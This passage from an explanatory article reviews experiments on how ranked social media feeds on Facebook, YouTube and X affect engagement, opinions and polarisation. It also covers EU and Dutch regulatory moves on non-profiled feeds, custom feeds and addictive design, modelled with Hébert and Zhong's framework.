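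The layout of the screen affects clicks too. In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, the top article in a list was about twice as likely to get a click as the bottom one. Suppose a hostile article at the top gets 30 clicks and a calm one at the bottom gets 20. In equal positions, the hostile article would get only about 15 clicks for every 20 on the calm one, so readers prefer the calm one. Researchers can correct for the effect of position by shuffling the list, as that team did.

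Shuffling doesn't reveal why people click. Freeman School of Business' *Rage clicks* describes research by Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz, who showed political posts to more than 500,000 Americans on Facebook. People commented on and reacted to posts that clashed with their political views much more than posts they agreed with, especially when the posts seemed to threaten their core values. Mochon and Schwartz call this the *confrontation effect*. One person may comment on an opponent's post because she enjoys debate and would have looked for it anyway, and another because it upset her and she wishes she had never seen it. A ranking system gets the same information from both comments. The same ambiguity arises in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where time spent on a feed can reflect either enjoyment or habit.

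People often find accounts to follow in the ranked feed, so the list of accounts they follow can partly reflect the platform's influence, even though it looks like a more deliberate choice. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment on X in which exposure to the ranked feed changed whom people followed, and the change lasted. The chronological feed in these studies relies on the list of followed accounts. Comparing it with the ranked feed therefore leaves out any influence the platform has already had on the list, and may understate the platform's part in what people see.

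Survey answers avoid some of these problems but have others. People may say what they think a researcher wants to hear, or describe the reader they would like to be. Someone who asks for fewer angry posts might find the result dull and close the app. To learn what people would choose, researchers would have to give them a working alternative and enough time to find out whether they like it.

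## Experiments that change the information and measure beliefs

People who read a lot of angry posts may have been angry already, so comparing them with other users cannot show what effect the posts had. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly assigning users to different feeds and then asking everyone the same questions. Most such experiments compare one feed with another and measure policy opinions or affective polarisation. Hébert and Zhong's prediction instead concerns how sure users are when they act, compared with how sure they would have been if they had chosen the information themselves.

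### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users, and they published the results in 2023. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. This changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less but, as Clementson notes, it did not measurably change several political attitudes over three months. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues gave Facebook users less content from like-minded sources, which had no measurable effect on polarisation.

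In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, during the experiment, and that these had reduced untrustworthy news in people's feeds. If so, Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less untrustworthy news than usual. Their comparison would still be a fair test of that ranking, but weaker evidence about the ranking Facebook normally used.

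Experiments in which people leave a platform have found larger effects. According to Gauthier and colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. Deactivation during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Donald Trump, although this result missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. People who leave Facebook lose the ranking, their friends' posts and the adverts, and they gain free time, so these experiments can't show which change matters.

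### One-sided recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants answered questions about the policy and came back a week later to use the site. They could watch up to five videos, choosing each one after the first from four recommendations, and had to watch at least 30 seconds of each.

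The team randomly varied the recommendations. In the balanced version, two of the four recommended videos took the same side as the one the participant had just watched, and in the slanted version three did. Participants then answered the policy questions again, and the team averaged each person's answers on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The team ran the experiment three times, once on gun control and twice on the minimum wage, recruiting about 2,500 people each time.

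The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. In one experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer on the slanted version, while in another, those who began with a conservative video stayed 4.9 minutes less. These differences are large relative to the average visit of 23 minutes.

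The slanted version hardly changed policy opinions, with significant effects in only two groups, both in the third experiment. It made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on the minimum wage, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The team found no consistent effect on affective polarisation or trust in the media. The same change in a feed can therefore affect engagement and opinions quite differently.

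Liu and colleagues calculated that their experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on the policy scale. On the slanted version, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. The team takes this effect of the opening video as a sign that it would also have detected an effect of the recommendations.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the two versions of the site gave people very similar videos. A participant who picks at random from the slanted recommendations has a 75% chance of picking a video on the same side as the opening one at her first choice. The chance falls to 63%, 56% and 53% at the next three choices, because the recommendations follow whatever she watched last. Over the four choices, she sees on average only about half a video more from that side than she would on the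 balanced version.

The opening video makes a much bigger difference to what people watch. By the same calculation, people who start on opposite sides of the slanted version differ by about two videos out of five. If opinions shift in proportion to the number of videos watched, the recommendations should have about a quarter of the opening video's effect on opinions. The estimated effects of the opening video were two or three times the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect, so the experiments would usually have missed an effect a quarter as large as the opening video's.

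A fourth experiment avoided this problem by giving 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. The videos became steadily more extreme for some participants and stayed equally extreme for others. The escalation had no detectable effect on liberals, conservatives or moderates. Moderates did move slightly towards whichever side they watched, and almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new. This counts against the idea that escalating videos radicalise people within a single session.

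YouTube's real recommendations did not escalate in this way. The team analysed transcripts and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones, which fits the results from bots that copied real viewers. But the team collected recommendations that did not depend on a viewer's history, and it could not rule out effects that build up over months or occur in a small, susceptible group. Liu and colleagues also cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

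### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed the amount of hostility in users' feeds rather than the balance between political sides. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign and reordered their feeds with a browser extension, so they didn't need X's cooperation.

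*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint of the study, describes how a language model checked each political post for eight features, such as dislike of the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased judgement of political facts. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Before the researchers changed anything, about a third of the posts people saw were political, and about a third of those were hostile by this definition.

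After three days of normal use, the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra hostile posts, and people saw 23% more. The team measured affective polarisation by asking how warmly people felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees, both in short questions in the feed and in a survey after the experiment.

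| Effect compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

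All of these effects are statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth after the experiment to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But the effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, equivalent to between a few months and nearly six years of that rise. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

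The two experiments changed the number of hostile posts by very different amounts. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would have been hostile without the intervention. A 91% cut removes about 15 of these, while a 23% increase adds about four, yet the two changes had effects of similar size. The first few hostile posts may do most of the harm, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare this way.

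Participants probably did not guess what the researchers wanted to find, because 74% said the extension had no effect on their experience of X. The researchers did not remove any posts. Chenyan Jia, a member of the team, told Northeastern Global News that this was because of concerns about censorship.

It is less clear whether a company could make the same change without losing users' attention. The preprint reports no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, and concludes that any effect would be small. But people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of the posts they saw, compared with 5.0% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. The experiment was too small to show whether these differences were real. If they were, likes fell by about a sixth and reposts by more than a third, which an advertising company would notice.

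The preprint also found that hostile political posts did not attract more engagement than moderate political ones, though political posts in general attracted more than other posts. An engagement ranking may therefore spread hostility mainly by spreading political posts. The models of popularity ranking are built on a different assumption, that the keenest sharers give extreme items an advantage over moderate ones.

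An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España argued that the study helps explain the mixed results of earlier experiments. Changing which side people hear from often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. The expert warned against generalising from the size of the effect, because participants already had very political feeds and the election campaign was at its most heated. The experiment measured only feelings, not how sure people were of any factual claim, so it neither supports nor contradicts the prediction of extreme beliefs.

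### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked feed or the chronological feed and paid them to use the assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological feed. Some participants therefore had to switch the ranking on, others had to switch it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

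The table compares each group of switchers with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switched the ranking on | Switched the ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
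| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, but none in the last column are. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events, switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction. The second estimate is more precise because three-quarters of the participants were in that comparison. Its plausible range, calculated from the published p-value, is about −0.03 to +0.06, which excludes a reversal as large as the original shift.

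Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation. This may differ from Piccardi and colleagues' result because they moved only hostile posts, while switching feeds on X changed several kinds of content at once. X's ranked feed contained 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, 27% more posts by political activists, 21% more entertainment and 58% fewer posts from news organisations.

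The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the ranking's effect on whom people follow. Those who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. If they had then gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who have used the ranked feed for years already follow such accounts, and turning the ranking off doesn't change that. The same could be true of the participants on Facebook, which would explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect.

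People who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news than people who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics and still found the asymmetry, but they could not rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger wish for control.

These chronological users come closer to the user-chosen benchmark than any other group in a field experiment on feeds, because they had chosen a setting that shows posts from accounts they had picked. When they switched the ranking on, X's algorithm selected much of what they saw, and after seven weeks their opinions had shifted in one direction. Hébert and Zhong's platform instead makes users on both sides more extreme.

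Their model also implies that a feed can't push its users' average belief in a predictable direction if the users understand how it selects content. So the shift on X may mean that users didn't account for how the ranking promotes conservative posts. A single experiment can't prove this, because users who learn correctly will also shift in the same direction when the evidence in a particular period favours one side, and because policy priorities don't measure the probabilities users assign to claims.

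The effects on X seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, the parties grew further apart on these questions rather than shifting together, even though their feelings towards each other stayed the same. The sample was too small to compare the parties reliably, and the ranking may have changed since 2023 in ways that would alter the result.

### Chosen and assigned articles

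All of the experiments so far assign people a feed or a set of recommendations. To learn how much people's own choices matter, an experimenter also has to observe those choices. For example, Fox News readers disagree with MSNBC readers about many policies. Fox may have persuaded its readers (an *effect* of the outlet), or people who already held conservative views may have chosen Fox (*selection*).

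De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, developed a method for telling the two apart, the preference-incorporating choice and assignment design. They first asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network, a cookery channel. After some unrelated questions, a random half chose an article to read, and the researchers assigned the others one at random. The Fox article opposed legalising marijuana and the MSNBC article supported it, but they were otherwise almost identical. Everyone then answered ten questions about marijuana, which the team combined into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

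It is easiest to see why the design needs both groups if there are only two articles. People who would choose Fox read the Fox article whether they have a choice or not. So if one group must read Fox and another may choose, any difference between them comes from people who would have chosen MSNBC:

average opinion if everyone reads Fox − average opinion if everyone chooses = share who choose MSNBC × effect of Fox on those people

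Suppose the two averages are 0.42 and 0.40, and 40% of people choose MSNBC. Reading Fox instead must then have made those people 0.02 ÷ 0.4 = 0.05 more conservative. If a recipe is added as a third article, the same subtraction mixes the effects on people who would have chosen MSNBC with those on people who would have chosen the recipe, so the team asked everyone for their preference at the start.

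Among people who chose for themselves, Fox readers were 0.16 more conservative about marijuana than MSNBC readers. When articles were assigned, reading Fox instead of MSNBC made people more conservative by 0.035 if they preferred Fox and by 0.018 if they preferred MSNBC, although the second estimate was not statistically significant. That first gap would therefore have shrunk by about a tenth if everyone had read the Fox article, or by about a fifth if everyone had read the MSNBC article, with selection accounting for the rest.

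"Selection" here includes everything that happened before the experiment. Someone may prefer Fox because years of watching it changed her views, just as people on X kept following accounts that the ranking had introduced them to. The design measures how one more article affects people with a given preference, but it can't show where the preference came from.

People who preferred the cookery article moved by 0.04, at least as much as those who wanted political news. When people choose their own reading, those who prefer cookery avoid political articles, so the articles don't persuade them in either direction. But a ranked feed can show them politics even if they opened the app for recipes.

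These estimates are fragile because stated preferences are an imperfect guide to real ones. Between 16% and 19% of the people who could choose picked a different article from the one they had said they wanted. The team calculated that the effect on cookery readers would be statistically indistinguishable from zero if people grouped by stated preference differed in opinion from people grouped by actual choice by an average of just 0.01 on the scale. Without any assumption about how the two groupings are related, none of the effects on opinion would be significant.

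Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, points out that the result also depends on the alternative the researcher offers. More people will avoid a Fox article if the alternative is a satirical article than if it is sitting and doing nothing. This changes which people still choose Fox, so the estimated effect on them may be larger, smaller or reversed. A choice between articles also doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one.

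Srinivasan asks participants for the smallest payment they would accept to watch a political advert. The computer then draws a payment at random. If the draw is at least as high as the participant's figure, she watches the advert and receives the drawn payment. Otherwise she does neither. This gives her a reason to answer honestly, because naming too high a figure could make her miss a payment she would have accepted, and naming too low a figure could commit her to watching for less than her true minimum.

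Srinivasan used this method in an online experiment that recruited 883 Americans, with adverts for and against gun control. The advert against gun control reduced support for it by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect was similar for willing and unwilling viewers. The advert in favour had no significant average effect on support. However, among the third of viewers who had asked for the least money to watch it, it raised gun control by 0.33 places in a ranking of five issues by priority, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.66. If that result is real, an experiment that ignored willingness to watch would have missed an effect on the people most likely to see the advert.

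### The missing experiment

None of these experiments lets people choose their information freely and decide when they have learned enough, and then records their beliefs at the moment they act. Milli and colleagues came close to free choice by building feeds from posts that users said they wanted, but those feeds contained only ten posts. Donkers and Ziegler (2025) controlled the information much more tightly in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*. They asked 122 people to form an opinion on a universal basic income by using a small social network they had built, where 30 AI agents had already debated the subject. The researchers set the balance of recommendations and gave everyone exactly ten minutes. When the agents were polarised, participants found the debate more emotional and were more aware of belonging to a group.

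| Experiment | Who chose the information | Time spent | When the researchers asked their questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first three experiments | Participants, from four recommendations at a time | Up to five videos | After the last video |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X's ranking, with the researchers' changes | As much as participants liked, over ten days | During use and after the experiment |
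| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking, or the accounts participants followed | As much as participants liked, over seven weeks | At the end |
| De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues | Participants or researchers, from three sources | One article | After the article |
| Donkers and Ziegler | A recommendation system with a set bias | Ten minutes | After the ten minutes |

The timing of the questions matters because Hébert and Zhong predict what users believe when they stop. A survey on a date chosen by the researchers mixes people who made up their minds weeks ago with people who are still undecided. Answers can also change quickly. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the effect on anger was clear when users were asked in the feed but gone by the final survey.

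Averages can also hide the predicted effect. If a feed makes half its users much surer of policy A and the other half much surer of policy B, their average opinion stays in the middle. To detect the effect, researchers would have to compare how far each person's beliefs moved from where they started.

A laboratory could reproduce Hébert and Zhong's example almost exactly. Each participant guesses which of two boxes, A or B, contains a prize, and starts with no idea which it is. A right answer earns $5, a wrong answer loses $5, and each minute she spends before answering costs $1. The experimenter gives her some money at the start so that she doesn't leave in debt. The computer sends reports that name one of the boxes, and shows her how often such reports are right and how long they take to arrive on average. More accurate reports are rarer, as the entropy limit requires.

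One group chooses the accuracy of its reports and can change it or answer at any time. For the other group, the computer sets the accuracy to keep people waiting as long as possible, and they choose only when to answer. In theory, the computer should choose 92%, but that would leave participants with no gain, so an experimenter might prefer 90% to give them a definite reason to stay. The formulas then predict these averages.

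| | Participants choose the accuracy | Computer sets the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a report | 73% | 90% |
| Average wait | 1.1 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| Average winnings from the answer | $2.31 | $4.00 |
| Average cost of the wait | $1.11 | $3.68 |
| Average gain | $1.20 | $0.32 |

Each participant would also say how sure she is of her answer. A variant of Srinivasan's payment method could reward her for reporting this honestly. She names the lowest chance of winning at which she would swap a bet on her answer for a lottery ticket, and the computer then draws a ticket with a random chance of winning. If that chance is higher than the one she named, she gets the ticket. Otherwise, she keeps her bet.

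A third group would receive exactly the reports that members of the first group had chosen, at the same times, and could choose only when to answer. If the two groups' beliefs differed, the act of choosing would itself have an effect. This comparison uses the logic of the choice-and-assignment design and would keep researchers from confusing the pleasure of being in control with the value of the information.

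The model predicts that 27% of people who choose their own accuracy would answer wrongly, compared with 10% of the others. The experiment would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The YouTube experiments needed thousands because they were designed to detect shifts of a few hundredths on an opinion scale.

People may well behave differently, and the experiment would show how. Those who choose for themselves might ask for 90% accuracy or more, since participants in Ambuehl and Li's experiment especially liked signals that might make them certain. The computer would then not make anyone's beliefs more extreme. People in the second group might give up after two minutes without a report, although their prospects are as good as when they started. In that case a real platform could not keep users with rare, strong signals for as long as the model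 implies. Or they might wait for the report and then say they are 99% sure, which would mean they had misread it.

A laboratory experiment would impose the limit on learning artificially, and its questions about a box would not involve political loyalties. Researchers could test real feeds with a browser extension like Piccardi and colleagues', asking participants about facts that official figures will soon settle, such as next month's inflation rate. They would randomly assign participants to either X's ranking or a tool for choosing their own sources and topics, and let them submit an answer and their degree of confidence whenever they felt ready. The main difficulty is that most people who scroll through political posts are not about to answer a question, and asking them to do so would turn them into the purposeful readers assumed in the model.

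## Proposals to give users control over their feeds

Courts and regulators have started to change feeds, but no one has yet compared feeds experimentally with freely chosen information. The benchmark in which users choose their own information offers one way to judge these changes. The voter who starts at 50:50 gains 0.24 when she chooses her own information and nothing when the platform chooses, so a reform helps her if it lets her keep some of that gain. The same reform may not help her vote correctly, because she is right 92% of the time when the platform chooses and 73% when she does. The calculations below apply Hébert and Zhong's formulas to reforms they do not study.

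### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on *profiling*, meaning predictions from data about each user. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, explains how two other provisions support this right. Article 27(3) requires platforms to make the choice between feeds easy to reach, and Article 25 prohibits manipulative design.

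Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025 because Facebook and Instagram made the non-profiled feed hard to find and switched users who chose it back to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another section. Golunova (2025) reports in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* that the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta on 2 October to preserve users' choices. The judges reasoned that making people choose again at every visit leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

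Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months, but made them for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then Meta had stopped disputing in the appeal that it had broken the Act, though it still disagreed and planned to argue the point in full proceedings.

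Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") reported in late August that Meta seemed to comply with all the orders. Meta's appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court was still pending. Fabbri notes that if Meta wins, Dutch users may go back to the version available in the rest of the EU. Meta argues that the European Commission and European regulators should decide the question, not national courts. As of July, the Commission had not issued guidance on how platforms should design the control.

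The Dutch alternative is a chronological list of posts from followed accounts, as Bits of Freedom (2026) explained in a February update. This differs greatly from the benchmark, in which the voter picks the subject, strength and slant of every signal. On the chronological feed, she picks only which accounts to follow, and their owners decide what to write about and in how much depth. If she wants to choose between policies A and B tonight but those accounts are posting about football, her feed will show her posts about football.

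The chronological feed is better for her than the engagement-ranked one only if useful articles arrive at least about half as often as in the benchmark. Suppose her accounts post some articles of the strength she would choose, which are right 73% of the time, and other posts that tell her nothing about the policies. In the benchmark, the useful articles would reach her about nine times per unit of time. If they arrive six times per unit, she waits 0.17 units on average and gains 0.13. If they arrive fewer than 4.3 times, her time is worth more than the improvement in her vote, and she does better not to open the app.

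Article 38 does not require chronological order either. The court's order covered any "chronological or otherwise non-profiling-based" system, so a list of the country's most-shared posts might qualify. In Germano and colleagues' model, such a ranking draws readers away from the truth when people with extreme views share the most. The evidence that a chronological feed would change users' politics is also weak, since opinions hardly changed when researchers switched off the ranking on Facebook and X.

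### Custom feeds and tuning controls

Users could come closer to choosing their own information if they set the ranking of their feeds themselves or picked one that someone else had built. Bluesky, a social network, lets people subscribe to feeds made by other users. On other platforms, people can adjust the company's ranking with tools such as TikTok's "not interested" button.

These options could help even people who never use them. Suppose the voter can switch at any moment to the chronological feed, which is worth 0.13 to her. The ranked feed must then always be worth at least that much to her, or she will switch. The platform's best plan now takes her to a belief of 0.87 instead of 0.92, and her average wait falls from 0.42 to 0.30. Even if the platform owns both feeds, it has a reason to keep her on the ranked one, because she would spend only 0.17 units of time on the chronological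 one.

The platform will make the concession only if users know about the alternative and the platform expects them to take it. An option that resets whenever someone closes the app puts much less pressure on the platform. The Dutch orders could therefore have a larger effect than the number of people who switch would suggest.

There is little public evidence on how many people use such controls. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on how often users switch to a non-profiled feed, give explicit feedback or change other settings. In YouGov's poll, more Americans preferred chronological feeds than algorithmic ones, but that does not show how many would look for the setting. Usage alone would not show that a control works. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) criticises TikTok for reporting how many people adopt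 its tools but not how the tools affect their recommendations.

Many people steer feeds indirectly, through what they click. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) asked 100 users of recommendation platforms whether they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw, and 32 said they had. Some people take part in organised campaigns to promote authors they believe the algorithm suppresses.

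In the paper's model, a recommender sees only some of its users' reactions and fills in the rest from the strongest patterns in the data. A small group with unusual tastes adds too little to those patterns, so the system shows its members whatever the majority likes. Such a campaign could change this if enough majority users interact with a niche item, because the system would then pick up the minority's pattern and start to serve that group better. If they interact with it too much, however, the system will treat them as members of the minority.

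Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on records from the book-rating site Goodreads. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then trained it again on altered records in which 80% of the readers who mostly liked bestsellers also added niche titles to their shelves. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved considerably, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

In the model, a platform that earns from engagement also benefits when users campaign to steer it by clicking, because their clicks are extra engagement. The campaign can correct the platform's estimate of people's tastes, but it does not change how the platform earns money. Users also have to spend attention on items they would otherwise have skipped.

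Court rulings may give companies another reason to let users control their feeds. The EU's Court of Justice has set out a test for when a company is liable for content that its algorithms spread. Hof (2026) describes in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* how a German court then named the social networks Bluesky and Mastodon as examples of platforms that could keep the legal protection given to hosting services. Hof thinks the court misunderstood Bluesky's feeds but values its reasoning about user control.

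In *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, Johnson (2026) objects to a German ruling that made Meta liable for fake investment adverts because of how its advertising algorithms operate. Johnson argues that policymakers should pursue the fraudsters instead of discouraging companies from ranking content. The benchmark partly supports this objection. A voter with limited capacity needs help finding the few posts that bear on her decision, and a network that stopped ranking posts for fear of liability would leave her to find them herself.

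### Paying with money

A platform that sold information for money would have no reason to make the voter wait, so it would send her the benchmark signals, as Hébert and Zhong argue in an earlier version of their paper.

This removes the waste but does not necessarily make her better off. A seller who knows that these signals are worth 0.24 to her can charge her the full amount, which leaves her with no gain, as on the free platform. But the seller receives what she gives up, whereas on the free platform much of it is lost in waiting. She would keep some of the gain only if sellers competed or didn't know how much the information was worth to her.

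Charging a price also excludes some people. Suppose equal numbers of voters have prior beliefs in A of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the seller has to charge everyone the same price. The seller profits most by charging 0.24, and at that price only the undecided voters, those with a prior of 0.5, buy.

| Prior belief in A | Most she would pay | Correct votes with the free platform | Correct votes with the paid service |
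|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 92% | 73% |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 85% | 60% (does not buy) |
| 0.7 | 0.005 | 76% | 70% (does not buy) |

Across the three groups, the share of correct votes falls from about 84% to 68%. Part of the fall comes from undecided voters, who now stop reading sooner, and the rest from people who no longer read at all.

Hébert and Zhong acknowledge this problem of reach, citing *The New York Times* as a provider that charges, and expect that platforms have good reasons for staying free. They use the argument to explain why free and paid information differ in kind, and do not recommend that platforms start charging.

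Charging users changes how a platform ranks posts only if its revenue stops depending on attention. A platform that sold an advert-free version but ranked posts the same way would still dilute its content. A newspaper could have a similar incentive if long reading times led to subscription renewals. In *Engagement vs. Commitment*, Yan and Miller (2026) examine how partisan and balanced articles in a European newspaper affect engagement and commitment, which they treat as separate outcomes.

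### Changing what the platform earns from

Another approach keeps the feed free but changes the engagement metric. The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to users' "explicit preferences" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). In Hébert and Zhong's model, the metric determines which beliefs the platform distorts, so this change could matter a great deal, depending on what the new metric rewards.

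Hébert and Zhong point out that a platform earning in proportion to how much its information improved the voter's decision would be essentially identical to one earning from all attention. Stronger signals always improve her vote, and the platform loses nothing from the time she spends waiting for them. It would again take her to 0.924 and leave her with no net benefit.

If the platform instead earned in proportion to the improvement minus the value of her time, its aim would match hers and it would send the benchmark signals. The wording of a satisfaction survey could determine which of these outcomes occurs. A user may well answer yes to "Did you learn something useful?" after a visit that gave her no net benefit. "Was this visit worth your time?" is closer to what the benchmark maximises. Meta asks whether individual posts were "worth your time", and a user could truthfully say yes about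 the one decisive article even if she resented everything she scrolled past to reach it.

A change of metric can also make things worse. If platforms took "explicit preferences" to mean likes and shares, they would increase the rewards that crowd out the truth in Germano and colleagues' model. Facebook's 2018 update did something similar, and the researchers found signs of greater polarisation among Italian internet users afterwards. Asking users directly what they want avoids that problem but creates others. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from posts that people said they wanted, the feeds were less angry but contained less from the other political side.

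TikTok rejects the Commission's findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says users already have "direct and intuitive control". According to Chan, the Commission believes the "not interested" button does little to reduce how often TikTok recommends harmful videos.

### Rules against addictive design

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, objecting to its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission wanted TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll and introduce effective screen-time breaks, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. It considered the existing time-management tools ineffective because users can easily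 dismiss them. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook (NL Times, *Addictive design*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (6 November 2026) concerns "rabbit holes" of repeated videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials said no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking before. TikTok can still respond to the preliminary findings, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

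The Commission worries about rabbit holes made up of many similar videos in a row, each of which may be harmless by itself, whereas the platform in Hébert and Zhong's model shows mostly irrelevant content and then one very strong signal. A rule that broke up runs of similar videos would not prevent this strategy.

TikTok already tries to break up these runs by not recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes, according to Isola, but its risk report does not state how much repetition it allows. TikTok rated the risk "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them, partly based on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Those removals are weak evidence that this safeguard reduces the risk, because it applies to videos that break no rules.

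Screen-time breaks and the end of autoplay would make continuing less convenient, which in the model means a higher cost of time. The next table shows how the platform responds when the voter's cost rises from 2 to 3 or 4. The last two columns cover two cases. In one, the extra cost is a real loss to her, for instance because the app has become annoying to use. In the other, the change only reminds her of the time she is spending, so she behaves as if her time were worth more while its true value stays at 2.

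| Cost of time | Stopping belief | Average wait | Wrong votes | Gain if the extra cost is real | Gain if it is only a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 19% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 26% | 0 | 0.24 |

Whether the extra cost of time on the app is real or only apparent, the voter spends less time there and ends up with less extreme beliefs. If the cost is real, she is no better off, because the platform adjusts its signals until she is again only just willing to stay. A reminder that doubles the apparent cost of her time gives her almost all of the benchmark gain, because she then leaves close to when she would have chosen to.

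The benefit of a break depends on whether it helps people act on what they already want. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model it does, because users keep scrolling after they have had enough. An interruption that only irritates people would reduce their time scrolling without making the rest of it more worthwhile.

Some critics want the EU to go further. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, calls for binding design rules and cites Amnesty International's research on children whom TikTok's feed led to depressive and suicidal content. That research concerns direct harm to children's wellbeing, which the voter model does not include. The case for protecting children does not depend on whether the rules change how extreme anyone's political beliefs are.

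### Welfare, accuracy and disagreement

A reform can save users time, help them make correct decisions or reduce division, but in this model those aims often conflict. The table shows the effect of each reform on voters who all start at 50:50, with a time cost of 2 and independent signals.

| Arrangement | Each voter's gain | Correct votes | Pairs who vote differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-ranked feed | 0 | 92% | 14% |
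| Chronological feed with six useful articles per unit of time | 0.13 | 73% | 39% |
| Ranked feed that competes with that chronological feed | 0.13 | 87% | 23% |
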